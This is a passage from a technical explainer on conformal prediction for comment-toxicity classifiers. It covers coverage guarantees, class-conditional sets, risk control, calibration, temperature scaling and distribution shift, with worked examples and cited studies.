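A site that doesn't want to fix the error rate in advance can compute a p-value for each label instead. Campos and colleagues count the calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, add one, and divide by n + 1. For the comment scored 0.55, the p-value is 4/20 = 0.20 for "toxic" and 3/20 = 0.15 for "non-toxic". The set includes every label whose p-value is above α, which gives the same sets as the table.

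### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies only on ranks. Take the 19 calibration comments and one new comment, and give each the nonconformity score of its true label. If the 20 comments are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest and so on up to the highest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest. In that case its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, so its true label is in the set. In general:

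P(the set contains the true label) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up k adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it further. The argument doesn't assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so even a bad classifier gets 90% coverage, although more of its sets contain both labels. Because the argument assumes exchangeability, the guarantee can fail when the new comments come from a different source.

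The calibration set must also have enough comments for the k-th score to exist. At an error rate of 10%, the minimum is nine. With eight, k is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, so there is no k-th score and the only safe choice is to give every comment both labels.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new comments. A site draws one calibration set and uses its threshold for a long time, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, when the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration comments, the actual coverage is below 90% for 42% of calibration sets and below 80% for 8% of them. With 1,000 comments, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

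### Both labels or neither

The site keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so at least one label always has a probability of 0.5 or more. If q is at least 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 or lower, so the more likely label always passes, and sometimes the other one does too. If q is below 0.5, the cutoff is above 0.5, so at most one label passes, and sometimes neither does. A single threshold can therefore produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both.

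Roughly, empty sets appear when the classifier's accuracy exceeds the target coverage, and sets with both labels appear when it falls short. A true label has a nonconformity score below 0.5 exactly when the classifier gives that label the higher probability, so q is below 0.5 when the classifier labels at least k calibration comments correctly. In the example it labels 17 of 19 correctly, which is enough for a target of 80% or 85% but not for 90%, where k is 18.

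This matters for toxicity because high accuracy is easy to achieve when toxic comments are rare. In the Civil Comments sample where 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier that calls everything harmless is 92% accurate. A reasonable classifier would therefore produce no sets with both labels at a 90% target. The same thing happens with images. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024), a network with 94.6% accuracy produced sets with an average of 0.91 labels at a 90% target, so at least 9% of the sets must have been empty.

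An empty set is always an error, since it can't contain the true label. In effect, the algorithm uses up its 10% error allowance by leaving unlabeled the comments the classifier is least sure about. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that this is useful because if the error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the remaining predictions should be correct.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat both kinds of set as a refusal to decide, interpreting a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. Interpreting an empty set as novelty makes sense if the nonconformity score measures distance, because a comment can be far from both the toxic and the harmless examples. It doesn't work if the score is one minus the label's probability. The comment scored 0.55 has an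 empty set at 80% confidence and both labels at 90%, though it is equally novel at both levels.

Their main result is a formula for the error rate among sets with a single label, which are the ones a site can act on. Sets with both labels never err and empty sets always do, so the single labels account for the rest of the errors:

error rate of single labels = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

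Suppose a site processes 1,000 comments at an error rate of 10%. If 300 sets have both labels and 700 have one, about 100 of the 700 single labels are wrong, or 14%. If 80 sets are empty and 920 have one label, about 20 of the 920 are wrong, or 2%. The site can estimate the share of wrong single labels from new comments without labelling them. But the formula assumes that the sets are wrong at the rate α, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that a fixed calibration set has to be large for that to be approximately true.

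Ignoring the mix of sets can be very misleading. In *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, Krstajic (2020) criticises drug-discovery researchers who present coverage as if it were accuracy. He lists four possible results that all have 86% coverage. The last column of the table shows the formula's value for each.

| Both labels | One label, correct | One label, wrong | Empty | Error rate of single labels |
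|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 0% | 14% | none given |
| 50% | 36% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| 15% | 71% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| 0% | 86% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

The first three rows contain both empty sets and two-label sets, so they would require a different nonconformity score from the one used here. Still, Krstajic is right that a coverage figure means little without the share of single-label sets alongside it.

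### Coverage within each class

Average coverage can also hide a complete failure on toxic comments. If 10 of 100 comments are toxic, a system that always answers "non-toxic" has 90% coverage and misses all ten. The algorithm allows this because, when fewer than 10% of the calibration comments are toxic, they may all have nonconformity scores above the threshold, which then depends only on the harmless comments.

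Class-conditional conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage among toxic comments and 90% among non-toxic ones. It computes one threshold from the toxic calibration comments and another from the non-toxic ones. For a new comment, it compares each label's score with that class's threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true class. This guarantee is weaker than the ideal of 90% coverage for every individual comment, which no method can guarantee in general without assumptions about the data.

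For example, suppose the classifier often gives toxic comments low scores, so the threshold is 0.85 for "toxic" and 0.30 for "non-toxic". The site keeps "toxic" for any comment that scores at least 0.15 and "non-toxic" for any comment that scores at most 0.30. Comments between 0.15 and 0.30 get both labels. The proof uses the same rank argument within each class, since a new toxic comment is equally likely to have any rank among the toxic calibration comments.

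This requires many more labels. In the random sample of Wikipedia comments, 0.9% were attacks, so 1,000 random comments would contain about nine. Nine is the minimum for a 90% target, and the threshold would then be the highest nonconformity score among them. Collecting 1,000 attacks would take about 110,000 random comments. A site could instead look for attacks among blocked users' comments, but it would have to assume that these resemble the attacks found elsewhere.

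### Limiting one kind of error

A site that only needs to limit how many non-toxic comments it flags can use the non-toxic half of the class-conditional method by itself. It takes n non-toxic calibration comments, sorts their toxicity scores and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest. It then flags every new comment that scores above the threshold. On average, it will mistakenly flag at most a share α of future non-toxic comments. Non-toxic comments are plentiful, so this calibration set is easy to collect.

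Angelopoulos and Bates applied this method to Detoxify, a BERT-based toxicity classifier from the company Unitary, using multilingual comments from Wikipedia talk pages. With the false-flag rate limited to 10%, the system caught 70% of the toxic comments. For example, it missed a French remark that someone's speech had as much effect as a rabbit's fart on an oilcloth, and it wrongly flagged an Italian comment that agreed with another user and asked whether this was supposed to be a free encyclopedia.

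The guarantee covers only the 10% limit on harmless comments flagged. The 70% of toxic comments caught is a measured result, and a weaker classifier would catch fewer under the same guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, which depends on how common toxic comments are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 comments are toxic and the rates are exactly 10% and 70%. The system flags 70 of the 100 toxic comments and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags are correct. If 10% of the comments are toxic, 44% of the flags are correct. A site that removed flagged comments automatically would need a much lower α than 10%.

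Conformal risk control extends the method to errors of different severity. It replaces coverage with a loss, which can be any bounded number that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For example, a site might send every comment above some score to a moderator and count 1 for each threat it misses and 0.2 for each mild insult. Lowering the cut-off can only reduce this loss. The site chooses the highest cut-off at which the average loss on its n calibration comments is at most

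α − (B − α) / n

where B is the largest possible loss for one comment. The expected loss on a new comment is then at most α. With 1,000 calibration comments, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.00901. The site could miss four threats and 25 mild insults, which add up to 9. The limit has to be this low because the average includes all the harmless comments, which have no loss. If α were 0.1 and 8% of comments were toxic, the site could skip moderation altogether and still meet the target.

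A site might also want at least 90% of its automatic decisions to be correct. Conformal risk control can't guarantee this, because the error rate doesn't always fall when the site raises its confidence cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates use a related method called Learn then Test. For each cut-off, it uses the calibration comments that would be decided automatically to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It starts with high cut-offs, moves to lower ones, and stops before the bound exceeds 10%.

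This guarantee is also of a different kind, because it holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the random draw of the calibration set. If the classifier makes no mistakes on its most confident comments, the site needs at least 22 such comments to establish an error rate below 10% with that probability, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

### Coverage is not calibrated probability

Unlike a calibrated score, a 90% prediction set can't be read as a probability. When the set contains only "toxic", the chance that the comment is toxic can be far below 90%, as with the flags that were correct 7% of the time.

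Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that prediction sets can be uninformative even when the scores are perfectly calibrated and the true probabilities are known. Suppose every comment has exactly a 50% chance of being labelled toxic. A score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated, and no further data could improve it. But to reach 90% coverage, the prediction sets must contain both labels for at least 80% of the comments, with a single guessed label for the rest.

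A badly miscalibrated classifier can still produce accurate prediction sets. One of the hypothetical classifiers in the first section gives a toxicity score of 0.99 to toxic comments and 0.90 to harmless ones. Class-conditional conformal prediction sets the threshold for "toxic" at 0.01 and the threshold for "non-toxic" at 0.90, so every comment gets only its correct label. This works because the method uses how the scores for each class rank the comments, which is perfect here, and doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities.

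The two also differ in their guarantees. Conformal sets can have a guarantee for any classifier, but Gupta and colleagues prove that Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't guarantee approximate calibration for every classifier and every distribution of data, however many labelled comments are available. These methods produce a continuous range of scores, so two comments almost never get the same one. To learn what proportion of comments scoring exactly 0.8137 are toxic, a site would have to assume that the proportion is similar at nearby scores. Temperature scaling often works well because assumptions like this are often reasonable. Methods that group scores into a limited number of bins avoid the problem and can have a guarantee.

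Venn-Abers prediction, which Campos and colleagues also cover, is a compromise that returns probabilities. It fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new comment labeled toxic and once with it labeled harmless, and reports both results. One of the two is guaranteed to be calibrated, but the site doesn't know which. For example, a new comment that scores 0.92 could be added to the ten from the first section. If it is labeled toxic, the three highest-scoring comments (0.90, 0.92 and 0.95) are all toxic, and isotonic regression gives the new comment a probability of 1. If it is labeled harmless, isotonic regression averages it with the toxic comment at 0.90 and gives it 0.5. The gap is wide because ten comments provide little evidence.

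### Temperature scaling and prediction sets

Developers often apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, on the assumption that better probabilities give better sets. For a toxicity classifier with the nonconformity score used here, it makes no difference at all. Let z be the comment's logit, and let m be z for the label "toxic" and −z for "non-toxic". The label's nonconformity score before and after scaling with temperature T is

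s = 1 / (1 + e^m)

s_T = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

Both fall as m rises, so scaling changes the scores but not their order. The k-th smallest calibration score still belongs to the same comment, and a new label's score stays on the same side of the threshold. With T = 2, the threshold in the 19-comment example drops from 0.62 to 0.56, so the site keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.44. The comment with a toxicity probability of 0.55 moves to 0.53 and still gets both labels, while the one at 0.80 moves to 0.67 and still gets only "toxic".

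Platt scaling can change the ordinary sets, because its second parameter raises the nonconformity scores of one label and lowers those of the other. The class-conditional sets stay the same as long as the scaling preserves the ranking of the comments, because each threshold depends only on the order within one class.

With more than two classes, a label's probability after scaling also depends on all the other logits, so the order can change. This has a small effect on this nonconformity score but a large one on adaptive scores, which are designed to make coverage more even across easy and hard cases. The best-known method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities through the label in question. A variant, RAPS, adds a penalty for long lists. Dabah and Tirer measured the effect of temperature scaling on a network that sorts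 images into 100 classes, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Nonconformity score | Labels per set, before | Labels per set, after | Coverage gap, before | Coverage gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the probability | 1.62 | 1.57 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| APS | 5.31 | 9.14 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| RAPS | 2.88 | 4.96 | 11.7 | 7.9 |

The coverage gap is the distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, averaged over the 5% of classes where that distance is largest. For the adaptive methods, temperature scaling made the prediction sets much larger but coverage more even across classes. Average coverage stayed at 90%, as the theory requires.

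Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found that six calibration methods, including Platt scaling, also increased set size. On the same 100-class image dataset, the methods reduced the ECE from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but enlarged the average APS set from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. Overconfident networks need temperatures above 1, which move probability from the top label to the many unlikely ones. APS then needs more labels to reach its threshold. The threshold also falls, but usually not by enough to compensate.

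Xi and colleagues therefore choose a temperature that gives small sets rather than accurate probabilities, and it is usually below 1. When BERT classified news articles into four topics, this reduced the average APS set from 2.1 labels to 1.9. A temperature below 1 makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities less accurate, so Dabah and Tirer recommend using separate temperatures for the probabilities and the sets.

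The conflict does not always occur. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) tests an adaptive score that relies mainly on the order of the labels, and a temperature of 1.3 gave both the lowest ECE and the smallest sets. Adaptive scores are still a poor fit for choosing between "toxic" and "non-toxic". The less likely label always brings the APS total to 1, so without added randomness the method gives both labels either to every comment or to none.

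## What the mathematics says about distribution shift

Conformal prediction works with any classifier, but its guarantee assumes that the calibration comments and the new ones are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Comments drawn at random from a single archive meet this condition, even if the archive covers 50 news sites and several years. A site that shuffles its archive, calibrates on one half and tests on the other will therefore get roughly its target coverage. But this test gives little evidence about coverage on next month's comments, which weren't part of the shuffle.

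### Where the proof uses exchangeability

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, rewrite the rank argument so that exchangeability enters at a single step. In the earlier example with 19 calibration comments and one new one, suppose someone reveals the 20 nonconformity scores of the true labels but not which one belongs to the new comment. If every order is equally likely, the probability that any particular score is the new comment's is

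n! / (n + 1)! = 1 / (n + 1)

or 1/20 here, which is where the 18 in 20 chance of coverage comes from.

If the new comment comes from a gaming forum with slang the classifier has never seen, its score is more likely to be among the highest. If the probability that it is one of the two highest rises from 10% to 30%, coverage falls from 90% to 70%. On a forum with easier comments, coverage would be above 90%. The texts can change without affecting coverage, as long as the scores of the true labels keep the same distribution.

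### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that holds for any data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

The sum runs over the n calibration comments.

- R is the list of all n + 1 nonconformity scores, with the new comment's score last. Rⁱ is the same list after the new comment and calibration comment i swap places.
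- d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.
- w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration comment i. The site chooses a number wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each comment in advance, then divides it by the sum of all these numbers plus one. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every wᵢ to 1.

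When the data are exchangeable, swapping two comments doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds. If the comment-label pairs are independent of one another, each distance is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration pair i and the new pair.

Suppose only the prevalence changes, from 9.6% to 2.5%. The distance dᵢ is then 0.071 for every calibration comment, and the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 13.7 percentage points. When all calibration comments come from one distribution, a more direct argument reduces this limit to 7.1 points, because the threshold is already fixed when the new comment arrives and the probability of a miss can't change by more than the distance between the distributions. The true loss is often much smaller than either figure, and coverage can even rise. Barber and colleagues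 also prove an upper limit on coverage, but note that without further assumptions nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

The bound uses the distance between the scores rather than the texts. Wikipedia comments and news comments are easy to tell apart, so the distance between the texts is close to 1 and a bound based on it would be useless. The distance between the scores can be far smaller if the classifier ignores the features that distinguish the texts. But *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring this distance requires the true labels of the new comments.

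The weights help when a site expects gradual change. Suppose each comment moves the distribution by 0.0001 and the site has 1,000 calibration comments, ordered by time. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is about 10 points. If each comment instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the bound falls to about 2 points. But the threshold is then only about as precise as one set from 200 equally weighted comments. Setting all weights to 0 removes the loss, but then every comment gets both labels.

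### When only the prevalence changes

Under label shift, the effect on a calibrated score follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. The odds that a comment x is toxic are

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | toxic) / P(x | non-toxic)]

The last factor depends only on the texts within each class, so it stays the same. The new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by

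r = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Converting the odds back to a probability gives the prior correction:

p′ = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

In the data that Kivlichan and colleagues use, 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the Civil Comments are toxic. If the two datasets differed only in this rate, r would be 0.24. The table also includes a rise from 9.6% to 40%, which gives r = 6.3.

| Calibrated score at 9.6% | Correct score at 2.5% | Correct score at 40% |
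|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

When the prevalence falls to 2.5%, a site that removes comments with at least an 80% chance of being toxic would have to raise its threshold on the old scale from 0.80 to 0.94. The correction subtracts 1.42 from every comment's logit, which Platt scaling can do.

Label shift affects the usual measures differently. Suppose a classifier gives 200 of 1,000 comments a score of 0.4, and 80 of them are toxic. It gives the other 800 a score of 0.025, and 20 of them are toxic. The scores are perfectly calibrated at this prevalence of 10%. The table shows what happens when the prevalence falls to 2.5%.

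| Measure | At 10% | At 2.5%, uncorrected | At 2.5%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ECE | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| Brier score | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.022 |

The AUROC compares toxic comments with non-toxic ones, so the ratio between them doesn't affect it. The ECE gets worse because only 13% of the comments scored 0.4 are now toxic. The Brier score still halves because most of the added comments are easy, non-toxic ones. A researcher who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that the classifier's probabilities had improved.

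The correction requires the new prevalence, which a site can estimate without new labels if the shift really is label shift. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, reviews several ways to do it. Counting the flagged comments gives a biased answer, but the site can adjust the count with the classifier's error rates:

π′ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

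If a classifier catches 70% of toxic comments, wrongly flags 2% of non-toxic ones and flags 3.7% of the new comments, the new prevalence is (3.7% − 2%) / (70% − 2%) = 2.5%. Another method corrects the scores for the current estimate of the prevalence, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats. In the example with two scores, the estimates fall from 10% to 8.1%, then to 6.9%, and eventually settle at 2.5%.

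These formulas give an answer even when their assumption is false. If the new site had no toxic comments but unfamiliar jokes raised the false-positive rate to 3.7%, the first formula would still give a prevalence of 2.5%.

### Coverage under label shift

Label shift leaves coverage within each class unchanged, because the scores within each class keep their distribution. Average coverage can change. Suppose ordinary conformal prediction covers 92% of non-toxic comments and 70% of toxic ones. Its average coverage is

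0.92 × (1 − π) + 0.70 × π

Average coverage is 89.8% when 10% of comments are toxic, 91.5% when 2.5% are, and 83.2% when 40% are. A site's average coverage could therefore rise as toxic comments became rarer, even if its prediction sets still missed the correct label for 30% of toxic comments.

Class-conditional conformal prediction remains valid when only the proportion of toxic comments changes, because coverage of at least 90% in both classes means coverage of at least 90% for any mixture of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that this method keeps its exact guarantee without an estimate of the new prevalence. However, its prediction sets can be larger.

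Even so, as with the flags in the previous section, a set that contains only "toxic" is correct less often when toxic comments become rarer.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also adapt ordinary conformal prediction. They weight each calibration comment by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. If the share of toxic comments falls from 9.6% to 2.5%, each toxic comment gets a weight of 0.26 and each non-toxic one a weight of 1.08. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new comment's own weight. Average coverage is at least 90% with the true ratios, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples when the ratios are estimated.

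One test used simulated data, and another used wine-quality ratings in which the shares of three classes changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Uncorrected prediction sets fell short of the target coverage in both tests. On the wine data, correcting with the true weights restored the target coverage, while estimated weights gave coverage slightly below the target.

Reweighting restores only average coverage, which can be a poor goal in toxicity detection. When the prevalence falls to 2.5% in the example above, average coverage is above the site's target. Reweighting then lowers the threshold, which can reduce coverage of toxic comments to below 70%.

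For calibrated probabilities, Podkopaev and Ramdas group the scores into bins and apply the prior correction to the observed frequency in each bin. They bound the remaining error by

2κ × (calibration error on the old data) + 2 × (largest error in the ratios) / (smallest ratio)

where κ is the largest class ratio divided by the smallest. In the example κ is 4.1, so even with perfect ratios the bound lets a calibration error of 0.02 grow to 0.17.

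Pure label shift fits medicine better than moderation. A disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic brings more patients without changing the symptoms each one has. People judge whether a text is toxic after reading it, so covariate shift fits moderation better.

### When the texts change

Under covariate shift, a classifier that gave every text its true probability of being toxic would stay calibrated. Ordinary calibration is weaker, because it only requires each score to be right on average over the texts that receive it. Suppose half the comments scored 0.8 are plain insults, all of them toxic, and the other half are sarcastic remarks, 60% of them toxic. The score is correct on average, since 80% of these comments are toxic. On a new site where 90% of the comments scored 0.8 are sarcastic, only 64% of the comments with that score are toxic.

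Weighted conformal prediction, the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more influence to calibration comments that resemble those on the new site. Its weights come from the density ratio:

w(x) = (density of text x on the new site) / (density of text x in the calibration data)

In the proof, the probability that a given score belongs to the new comment is no longer 1/(n + 1). For calibration comment i it becomes

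w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

and the threshold is the score at which these probabilities add up to 1 − α. If the ratio is exact and the chance that each text is toxic hasn't changed, the coverage guarantee holds again.

For example, suppose the five highest-scoring of the 19 calibration comments contain disguised spellings such as "id1ot", and the site gives these a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. A new comment with ordinary spelling brings the total weight to 14 + 15 + 1 = 30, and the threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of that, or 27. The 18 lowest-scoring comments have a combined weight of only 26, so the threshold rises from 0.62 to the highest score, 0.91. A comment with a toxicity score of 0.80 now gets both labels instead of only "toxic". If disguised comments had a weight of 4, a new disguised comment would get both labels whatever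 its score, because the combined weight of all 19 calibration comments would be less than 90% of the total.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They resampled the test data to create a known covariate shift and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true likelihood ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

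Estimating the density ratio requires only unlabelled data from the new source. The site trains a second classifier to tell new texts from calibration texts. If this classifier gives a text a probability g of being new, the density ratio is proportional to g / (1 − g), so a text with g = 0.75 gets a weight of 3.

This is much harder with text than with five numerical features. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw text, and even the lists of numbers that text encoders produce usually have 384 to 1,024 entries. With that many dimensions, the second classifier can often separate the two sources almost perfectly. Suppose it gives 1,000 calibration comments a probability of about 0.01 each and a new comment 0.99. The calibration comments then have a combined weight of about 10, and the new comment has a weight of 99, or 91% of the total. When the new comment's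 share is above α, no threshold is high enough, so the set contains both labels, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the site classify the comment.

If the second classifier is itself overconfident, the weights are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that weights from such classifiers also vary widely when the two sources barely overlap. For a new insult that never occurs in the calibration data, no finite ratio exists.

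Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this problem. Lin and colleagues replace the new comment's weight with the largest weight among the calibration comments, which prevents the set from automatically containing every label. They prove a separate coverage bound for this version. On multiple-choice questions for language models, the method kept coverage closer to the target than ordinary conformal prediction.

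In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold that varies with the input, and during training they pull it toward a multiple of the density ratio w(x). They don't need to estimate the whole ratio because, for any function h, the average of w(x)h(x) over the old data equals the average of h(x) over the new data, which the site can compute from unlabelled comments. Coverage is then correct up to an error term that they can control. Their experiments used crime statistics and images rather than text.

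A simpler option is to estimate the ratio from the classifier's scores instead of the text. With two labels, the scores have only one dimension. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the ratio is easier to estimate but the weights can be biased. The bias disappears if predictions made with a given confidence are correct equally often on both sites. The sarcastic remarks scored 0.8 violate this condition, and the site can't check it without labels.

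### When the mix of sources changes

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, study a more limited change. The calibration data come from several known domains, such as news sites and gaming forums, and the new data contain the same domains in unknown proportions. A domain classifier estimates the probability λₖ that a new comment belongs to domain k. The threshold is the smallest q for which

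Σ λₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where nₖ is the number of calibration comments from domain k and mₖ(q) is how many of them have a nonconformity score of at most q.

Suppose two domains, news and gaming, each have 99 calibration comments, and a threshold of 0.7 covers 95 of the news comments and 80 of the gaming comments. For a comment with an 80% probability of being from a news site, the sum is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92, so 0.7 is high enough. For a comment equally likely to be from either domain, the sum is 0.875, so the threshold has to be higher.

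Wang and colleagues prove that coverage reaches the target if the domain classifier is the best possible one. Coverage also holds under the weaker condition that, in every possible test mixture, comments given the same domain probabilities come from the domains in those proportions. If the site averages the domain probabilities over a batch of new comments, it is enough for the average to match the batch's true mix of domains, which is a weaker condition still.

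If the calibration comments have no domain labels, another version weights them by their similarity to the new comment and keeps only the most similar ones. Wang and colleagues support this version with experiments rather than a theorem. None of the theorems covers a forum unlike any in the calibration data, or a known forum that changes its rules.

### When people judge the same text differently

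Unlabelled comments can't reveal concept shift. Take the earlier example of a gaming forum whose new owners ban the phrase "you're trash". Suppose it has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic under the old rules, and its prediction sets cover 90% of each class. Another 50 contain the phrase, and their sets contain only "non-toxic". When the ban begins, the texts, the classifier's scores and any density ratio stay the same, so every method that uses only these produces the same sets. But 150 comments are now toxic, and the sets still cover only 90 of them. Coverage of toxic comments has fallen from 90% to 60%, while average coverage has fallen only to 85%.

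Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to prove an impossibility result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They assume that a site has unlimited labelled comments from the old source and unlimited unlabelled comments from the new one, but they assume nothing about how the two sources are related. Their proof constructs two possible worlds that the site cannot tell apart using these data.

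In toxicity detection, let B be a group of comments with familiar insults, and let A be a group of comments in unknown slang that the classifier labels harmless. The same comments in B are toxic in both worlds, and these toxic comments make up 5% of all comments. A makes up another 5%. Everything in A is harmless in one world and toxic in the other.

If A is toxic, it contains half of all toxic comments. To cover 90% of them, the site can miss at most 1% of all comments, so it must include "toxic" in the sets of at least 80% of A. It can't tell which world it is in, so it must do the same when A is harmless. There, 4% of all comments get an unnecessary "toxic" label. In general, the share of comments with an unnecessary label is at least

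m × (θ − α) / θ

where m is A's share of all comments and θ is the share of toxic comments that A would contain if it were toxic. The construction requires θ to be greater than α. More unlabelled comments don't help, and neither does randomising the sets.

The result shows that no method without new labels can guarantee class-conditional coverage in both worlds and also give the smallest possible sets in each. Coverage alone is still possible, since a site can always give every comment both labels. Assuming covariate shift or label shift avoids the result by ruling out some of the possible worlds, but unlabelled data can't show whether such an assumption is true.

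Han and colleagues measured this failure on images and recorded human movements. When they calibrated on one set of movement recordings and tested on recordings from a different sensor, average coverage was about 50% instead of 90%, and coverage of the worst class was almost zero. Class-conditional thresholds from the old data made practically no difference there, but on corrupted images they raised the worst class's coverage from 39% to 67%.

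The remedy is to label a sample from the new source. Han and colleagues use this sample to set a threshold for each class, with a chosen confidence that all the thresholds are high enough to meet the coverage target. For two classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 42 labelled comments per class to give a useful threshold. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a site would have to label about 1,700 random comments to find 42 toxic ones. More labels bring coverage down towards 90%, but halving the excess takes about four times as many.

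### Updating the threshold over time

If a site keeps receiving labels, it can also correct the threshold as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, changes the error rate it uses after each comment:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the one used for comment t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and the paper's value of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each covered comment raises it by 0.0005, so nine covered comments cancel one miss.

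The guarantee makes no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, every set contains both labels, so there are no misses and αₜ has to rise again. If it goes above 1, every set is empty, so every comment is a miss and αₜ has to fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T comments then gives

|average of errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181 / T. Average coverage is therefore within 1.8 percentage points of 90% after 10,000 comments, but after 1,000 comments the bound is 18 points, which is a weak guarantee.

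Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed-rate coverage dropped far below the target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive coverage stayed near 90%.

A guarantee about long-run average coverage is weak for moderation. A system that gave nine comments both labels and the tenth an empty set, and repeated this pattern forever, would have exactly 90% coverage without using the text of any comment. Average coverage can also meet the target while coverage of toxic comments falls below it. A site could run a separate update for each class, but the bound would then depend on the number of comments in that class. At a prevalence of 2.5%, 10,000 comments include about 250 toxic ones, and the bound guarantees only that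 coverage for those is within 72 percentage points of the target.

Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but it assumed a known amount of shift, a particular model of how the data change, and a fixed classifier. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three assumptions.

Tight control of average coverage also has a drawback when the data are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a constant step size moves the threshold after every comment, so coverage keeps fluctuating. They consider algorithms that must keep average coverage within a multiple of T^(−β) of the target after T comments, whatever the data. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still match the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up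 to a constant factor. Such an algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when average coverage is about to leave the permitted range.

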